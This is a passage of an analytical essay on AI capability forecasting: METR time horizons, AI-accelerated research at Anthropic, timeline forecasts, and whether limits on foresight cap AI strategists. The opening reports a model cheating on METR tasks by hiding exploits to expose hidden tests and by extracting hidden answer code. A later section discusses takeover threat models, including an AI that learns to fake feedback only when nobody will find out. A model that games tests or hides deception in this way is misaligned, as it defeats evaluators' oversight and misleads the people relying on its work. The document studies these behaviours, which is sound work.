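METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

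The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these runs. *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that it ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 11,400 hours. Presumably the low figure counts cheating as failure and the high one counts it as success. The high figure is more than four and a half doublings above the low one, or about 16 months of progress at the current rate.

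Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who needs software that works, not just software that passes the tests. But it probably understates what the model can do, because a run that ends in a cheat doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Cheating also took skill, since the model had to work out what the examiner had hidden and get at it through submissions that looked innocent. That is closer to outmanoeuvring an opponent than anything the task was meant to test. METR adds that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

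### Whether the horizon measures strategy

No other task in METR's suite involves an opponent, so the rest test planning but not strategy. Human working time is also a poor guide to how far ahead a planner must look. The Danish bicycle maker's manager might spend an afternoon comparing two leases and then be bound by the choice for ten years. The comparison is a four-hour task on METR's scale. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might do it excellently and still be unable to predict which shopping street will be empty in 2033. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could do a year's worth of connected work, which would be impressive, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to predict what would happen a year ahead.

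Results in one field are also a poor guide to results in another. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of paid work that found only a weak link, and the METR note reports that OpenAI found no relation between what a freelance programming job paid and whether models could do it. Nobody has measured a time horizon for negotiation or competitive strategy, and it isn't clear how anyone would.

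METR's newest tests come closer, because they include work that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

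Designing a test requires strategy on a small scale, because the designer has to anticipate how future models will behave, including how they might cheat, and won't know for months whether the test was any good. Models have improved at this task. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings seem to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. The most likely explanation is that a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's own staff, who are experts in designing tests.

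Going from clearly below to borderline above in one year is fast by most standards, but it can't be compared directly with a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not outperform trained forecasters, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

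OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, offers a different kind of evidence by reporting how agents do on tasks that the company's own researchers give them. The first two rows of the table show the success rates, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These rates count only tasks that the agent completed without human help. The last two rows come from fitting a curve like METR's to each month's pair of figures, taking the middle of each range as the task length. They are very rough because there are only two points per month.

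| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon for real research work doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. But the horizon itself is far shorter than METR's. In May, the best models' horizons had reached 16 hours, which was too long for METR's suite to measure. In October, OpenAI's researchers still saw agents fail on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

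Success also falls less from one row to the next than Ord's model predicts. With a constant failure rate, 46% success on one set of tasks implies 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reported 35%. The researchers may be delegating only the long tasks that suit the agents. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement over that period may also come from people learning what to delegate.

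Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models). The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. They were less sure about the future, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

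Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the institute gave six models real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI ability, so top benchmark scores weren't enough to do the staff's work to that standard. A pass mark doesn't show how close a model came, so the result is compatible with rapid progress.

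### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses this gap to argue against all forecasts that extend METR's line. Naam compares benchmark horizons with horizons calculated from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates the benchmark horizons of newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, because METR's chart stopped in May. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

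The ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google when the comparison is with the best model of 1 September, which has an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

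The slow growth depends on measuring the horizon at an 80% success rate. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. Whether the improvement or the unreliability matters more depends on the use. An agent that fails one short task in five can't run a payroll, but a strategist looking for one brilliant plan can discard nineteen bad ones, as long as someone can recognise the good one.

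Part of the gap also comes from timing different people. METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's task lengths are based on researchers who already know it. A task that takes one of these researchers two hours might take a newcomer a day, so a two-hour horizon on OpenAI's tasks could be longer on METR's scale. This can plausibly explain a factor of a few, but hardly a factor of 33.

Naam also responds to three objections from critics. One is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, and the agent's failure would not be evidence about its ability. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no system could reach 80%. This is much less of a problem for METR's suite, because people have completed most of its tasks.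 Without knowing how often OpenAI's own researchers succeed at the tasks they delegate, we can't derive a precise ratio from the 80% figures. The failure rates of 54% and 65% on longer tasks are better evidence for Naam's case.

Critics also question the index, which Epoch built to compare models. Converting its scores into hours assumes that their relation still holds for models that METR's suite can't measure. Nguyen and Fithian's results give some reason to doubt this, since the relation between difficulty and human time has already changed once. But the conversion would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten to bring the ratio for OpenAI down to three.

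The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies would understate what the best AI can do. The benchmarks don't suggest such a large lead, since an OpenAI model shares the top of Epoch's index with Anthropic's, and Fable 5.2 failed Epoch's employee test along with the other models. But labs differ in which tasks they delegate to AI and how well their tools fit their work, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's internal success rates by task length would help settle this more than another benchmark would.

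## AI research at Anthropic and whether progress speeds itself up

Forecasts that extend a trend line depend on the causes of the trend staying the same. Those causes could change if AI systems do AI research, because each gain in ability could bring the next one sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than they could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

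In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how sudden this would be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own code might go from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks or even hours, and that one small project could set this off alone. Hanson replied that ability consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which many teams develop and trade. He thought growth might become very fast but would spread across the economy without putting any single project far ahead. The recent evidence from Anthropic is mostly about the speed of progress and gives little indication of how widely it would spread.

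### A model with one crucial number

In a simple version of the argument, ability A depends on R, the total research done so far, and research proceeds at a speed proportional to ability:

A = R^r  and  dR/dt = k × A

The constant k sets the pace, and r sets how much ability rises for a given increase in research. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

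| r | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 12, 16, 22 months |

Progress speeds itself up if r is above 1, while below 1 ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth.

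The model assumes that AI does all the research, that r never changes and that nothing else is in short supply. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because researchers need scarce compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. Even this may be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If half of a project's time goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the project's speed.

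Recent estimates of r take a different form. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked how much each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index must add to research effort for progress to sustain itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports their threshold as 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%, and the actual effect as about 0.09. The actual effect divided by the threshold is about 0.6, and this ratio corresponds to r in the simple model.

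That estimate left out any improvement in AI's choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurement of that improvement, progress sustained itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only in a lab where AI directs everything. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, depending largely on how much of the work AI has taken over.

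### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of this process so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

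METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

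Other reasonable analyses of the same index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

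The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

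Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

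Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report credited AI with a significant speed-up of less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

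Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This threshold is hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli's rival explanation is compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more compute to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 times the labour if that compute also rises to 2.5 times its old trend.

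In that second case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The distinction matters for forecasting because a lab can copy AI labour cheaply, but has to buy chips and find electricity for them. Tadepalli also concludes that governments would do better to restrict compute for research.

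Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Combined growth can speed up in this way even if no single company's growth does.

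Reasoning models may also help explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capabilities was best described by separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. But reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so they were available for more than half of METR's baseline period. They therefore explain why progress is faster than in 2023 better than they explain a change after October 2025.

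### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise ability. If algorithms alone are to double overall progress, they must improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
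2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This seems to agree with the calculation, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of the report's staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

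The more objective evidence is consistent with a large effect but doesn't establish a tenfold one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) infers from the code figures that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes each line is as good and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

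METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey. But the experiment covered only one easily measured task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either adds over working without AI.

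If a tenfold gain in labour is real and keeps growing, the consequences could be drastic. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation, with each acceleration speeding up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI would have to keep adding labour faster than ideas become harder to find, and there would have to be enough compute to avoid slowing progress.

### The AI Futures Project brings its forecast forward

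The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the AI 2027 scenario, responded on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply an acceleration of about 1.7-fold due to AI alone (80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). They then asked when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which they define roughly as when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

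| Method | How it works | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff estimates of their own speed-up along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
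| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software progress can sustain itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulations | Keeps only the runs of the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Only the last method uses the project's full model of how automation changes the pace of research. The model simulates many possible futures with different values for uncertain quantities, and the forecasters kept only those with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. They got a later date when they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures.

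Even under the forecasters' most aggressive earlier assumptions, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached 1.7 by November. The February date therefore comes from the few that did, at the extreme end of a model that had just failed a test. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, those simulations reached 1.7 for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

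Several of the six methods also depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so the six aren't independent evidence. An error in either source would shift several dates together.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their dates have moved in both directions. The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 placed the intelligence explosion in 2027, and later forecasts moved it back. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A change this large within three months suggests the new dates could move a long way too.

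### Reasons to expect slower progress

*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the rapid growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. A developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold in a year while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. METR's measurements had not shown a slowdown by November 2026, though the predicted period runs through 2027.

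Cunningham and colleagues' estimate gives a different reason for doubt, because it implies that progress cannot sustain itself unless the choice of experiments improves. Ramez Naam found that agents do far worse on internal work than on benchmarks, which also makes it less likely that they will quickly take over research. METR explicitly limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and a lab's agents could improve quickly on those while remaining unreliable on everything else.

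However, people who expected little acceleration have a poor recent record. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although the lowest estimates from its analyses of the index are compatible with it.

### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher with limited computer time has to decide which experiment to run next, when to abandon a bad idea and what a surprising result means. These decisions are the part of AI research closest to strategy, because each one uses up resources and changes which later choices make sense, although they don't involve an opponent.

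Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure this skill separately from programming. It has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, carries them out on one H100 chip and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits without AI advice. Models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

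The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needs 10 to reach the same result, the model's multiplier is two. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

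The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' best, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two findings are compatible because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours improving a result by 5%. A model that is only slightly better at each stage might reach the expert's final result after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of two. That saving would matter to a lab short of chips, but final quality would matter more to someone who needs the best possible plan and has time to wait for it.

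The experiments were mostly not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with an invented component. Most of the better runs combined known methods. The experts invented nothing either, so the lack of invention may be due as much to the tasks and the 40-hour limit as to the models. Still, progress could slow if further gains require new ideas.

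Experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at distinguishing skill from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A strategist with the same habit might credit a lucky success to a good plan and reuse the plan.

Another test measured foresight directly by having models predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing the previous score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This progress is steady but much slower than a doubling every three months.

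Models also did worse without a clear measure of success. The researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to judge for themselves whether they were improving. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. No experts tried the harder version, and they might have struggled too. But strategists outside research usually have to work without a clear score.

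When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and rules for when to stop. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, at 53% higher cost, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include no improvement.

When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes skills they did not measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

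### From research to politics, business and war

The evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so an AI whose ideas were better but unfamiliar would score lower.

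Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Even a model that did both would be a good political scientist, but winning an election takes different skills.

Skill at choosing experiments should carry over best to decisions that people can test cheaply and often. The Danish bicycle maker could try twenty advertisements in Poland in a week, and an AI that knew which ones to test and when to stop would be valuable. The company could not try twenty distributors in the same way, because each contract would take years to judge and would change how the other distributors behaved. In war or diplomacy, unlike in experiments on a training script, a test can also warn an opponent, who may change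 plans or stage a misleading result.

Faster AI research could still lead to better strategists indirectly. If strategic skill rises with general ability, or if AI researchers find a good way to train it, a lab that makes two years of progress in one would develop a capable strategist sooner. But if strategy depends mainly on feedback from real markets and opponents, faster research would shorten only part of the wait, because the Polish launch would still take two years to produce a result.

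## The human chief executive with AI advisers: does foresight have limits?

Even if the Danish company could get results from Poland overnight, it might still be unable to predict events two years ahead, because too many small events can change the outcome. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this unpredictability limits every planner, however intelligent. They expect AI to surpass people within a few decades at programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but doubt that it will gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy. If they are right, even very fast growth in AI ability would not produce strategists far better than people.

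### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They think this is the right comparison because, like Bales, they expect people in a conflict with a hostile AI to use AI systems of their own.

They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits from strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out. Software, scientific papers and bridge designs are short-term work in this sense. A bridge has to stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is also short-term, while planning to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term.

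Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that simulates a decision and explains how it would improve a measure people understand. The Danish manager might hear that selling children's bicycles at a loss would win a tenth of the Polish market, decide whether that was worth the money, and check the result a year later. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy, and its only justification might be a vast tree of moves and countermoves, like the one behind a chess program's queen sacrifice. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly. Barak and Edelman see strong evidence that AI is useful for carrying out a strategy, less evidence that it can advise on one, and almost none that strategies too complex to explain work outside games.

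Chess is a discouraging precedent for the human-led firm. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Their case therefore depends on business and politics being much less predictable than chess.

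The firm might also be human-led only in name. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, one reader estimated that the head of Amazon could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in some 30 million times as much. If that extra information is useful, either the chief executive is missing it, or AI systems process it and the chief executive approves conclusions that the systems have largely settled. In the second case, short-term AI systems are already running the company.

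Barak replied that an AI chief executive need not be worse than a human one. He denied only that it would dominate people the way chess programs do. He added that people choose leaders partly because they trust them, so an AI would have to be far better to get the job. That trust gives human candidates an advantage, but it is unrelated to the limits of foresight and would shrink if AI-run firms began to make more money.

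### Would short-term AI be enough?

For an AI with its own aims to take control, Barak and Edelman argue, two hypotheses must both be true:

1. Someone will build a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They say that an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of what it did. They accept the first hypothesis for the sake of argument and dispute the second. If AIs with short-term goals are nearly as useful, people will have plenty of them, and a hostile system would have to defeat people equipped with them.

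Several of their claims support this picture. Short-term systems are easier to train because developers can score their work quickly. Developers may also be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. And checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler one. Undergraduates, for example, can learn quantum mechanics even though it took people thousands of years to discover. Most of AI's useful power might then come from systems that never plan far ahead.

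Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, agreed with much of this in a reply. He too expected AI's comparative advantage to be in short, well-defined decisions, and he was sceptical of stories in which an AI outwits humanity through extremely deep plans. His main objection was that companies could accidentally create AIs with long-term goals.

Suppose the bicycle company trains a programming AI on results, such as what customers write in the first hour after an update. The AI might learn to fake customer comments. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains against it, the AI may learn to stop faking comments, or to fake them only when nobody will find out later. In the second case, its goals must extend to what happens weeks ahead. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if training methods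 stayed roughly the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploitation of hidden tests resembles the first stage of his scenario, but it is not evidence that training against cheating produces long-term goals.

Christiano's scenario does not require superhuman foresight, and it weakens the comparison between the two firms. The human chief executive is safe only if the AI engineers and advisers are loyal to the company, because if they have aims of their own, they might side with the rival. Christiano still put the overall risk at only 10 to 20%, and regarded most of the essay's points as reasons to adjust such estimates rather than to dismiss the danger.

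### How much foresight better information buys

Barak and Edelman's central claim is that returns to intelligence diminish as the horizon grows. They use the weather as a model. Detailed simulations are much better than simple rules over a few days, but over a long enough period even the best simulation does no better than the average for the time of year. The essay quotes similar advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tells forecasters to skip questions so easy that a rule of thumb will do or so hard that no method beats guessing, and to work on the ones in between.

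The claim can be made exact for a system in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error *e* that doubles every *d* days, the error after *t* days is *e* × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit *E*, which happens after

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*)

days. Suppose errors double every three days and the starting error is one thirty-second of the limit. The error can double five times before it reaches the limit, so the forecast is useful for 15 days. A thousandfold better starting measurement allows about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That buys only about 30 more days. To forecast two years ahead, the measurement would have to improve by a factor of more than 10⁷¹, which no amount of intelligence could achieve.

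The result depends heavily on how quickly errors double:

| Improvement in the starting measurement | Extra foresight if errors double every 3 days | Extra foresight if errors double every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 days | 20 months |
| 1,000 times | 30 days | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 60 days | 10 years |

In both columns, each extra stretch of foresight requires multiplying the accuracy again, so returns diminish as Barak and Edelman say. But in the last column, a thousandfold improvement is enough to foresee the whole Polish launch and three years beyond it. Their essay gives no doubling time for markets or politics, and they say they don't mean "chaotic" in its strict mathematical sense. Their argument is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show that human planners are already near it.

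Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought the appeal to chaos was mistaken. In her account, chaos erases information about a system's starting point if the system settles into a fixed long-run pattern. The weather settles this way, but economic growth and technology have kept climbing for a very long time. Many processes also run at once at different speeds. A planner can start from the slow ones, such as building up capital or developing a technology, and work backwards to what to do this week.

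Barak answered that simple rules already capture the slow, predictable part well, and that the rest is mostly noise, which affects complicated rules more than simple ones. This is a fairly good answer for pure forecasting. Another reader's example of long-range prediction, that the sun has seven or eight billion years left, somewhat supports him, because anyone can look that up and nobody gains an advantage from it. His answer is less convincing for action, because the Danish company can benefit from having the cash to buy a Polish shop chain in 2028 without knowing in advance which one will be for sale.

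### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence among people. They used scores that Swedish men had received in the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched with later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
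| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that AI's main advantage over people will be processing large amounts of information, a skill that such tests roughly measure. If leadership depended mainly on that skill, they would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

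This inference is weak, because people need several qualities to become a chief executive. Suppose that nine independent traits matter equally and that intelligence is one of them. Someone three standard deviations above the mean on the nine combined will, on average, be only one standard deviation above the mean on each. Companies that picked almost perfectly would then have chief executives about as intelligent as those in the table, even though more intelligence would make each of them better at the job.

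The table also contains some evidence for the other side, since scores rise with the size of the company. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, an analysis of the same Swedish data that one reader pointed to, found that ability rose steadily with company assets and pay, though the effect was not very large. Christiano called the test scores the weakest part of the essay, and Edelman agreed that they might be. The data also cover only the human range, so they can't show what would happen if a chief executive could read everything the company had ever recorded.

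### When a small advantage is enough

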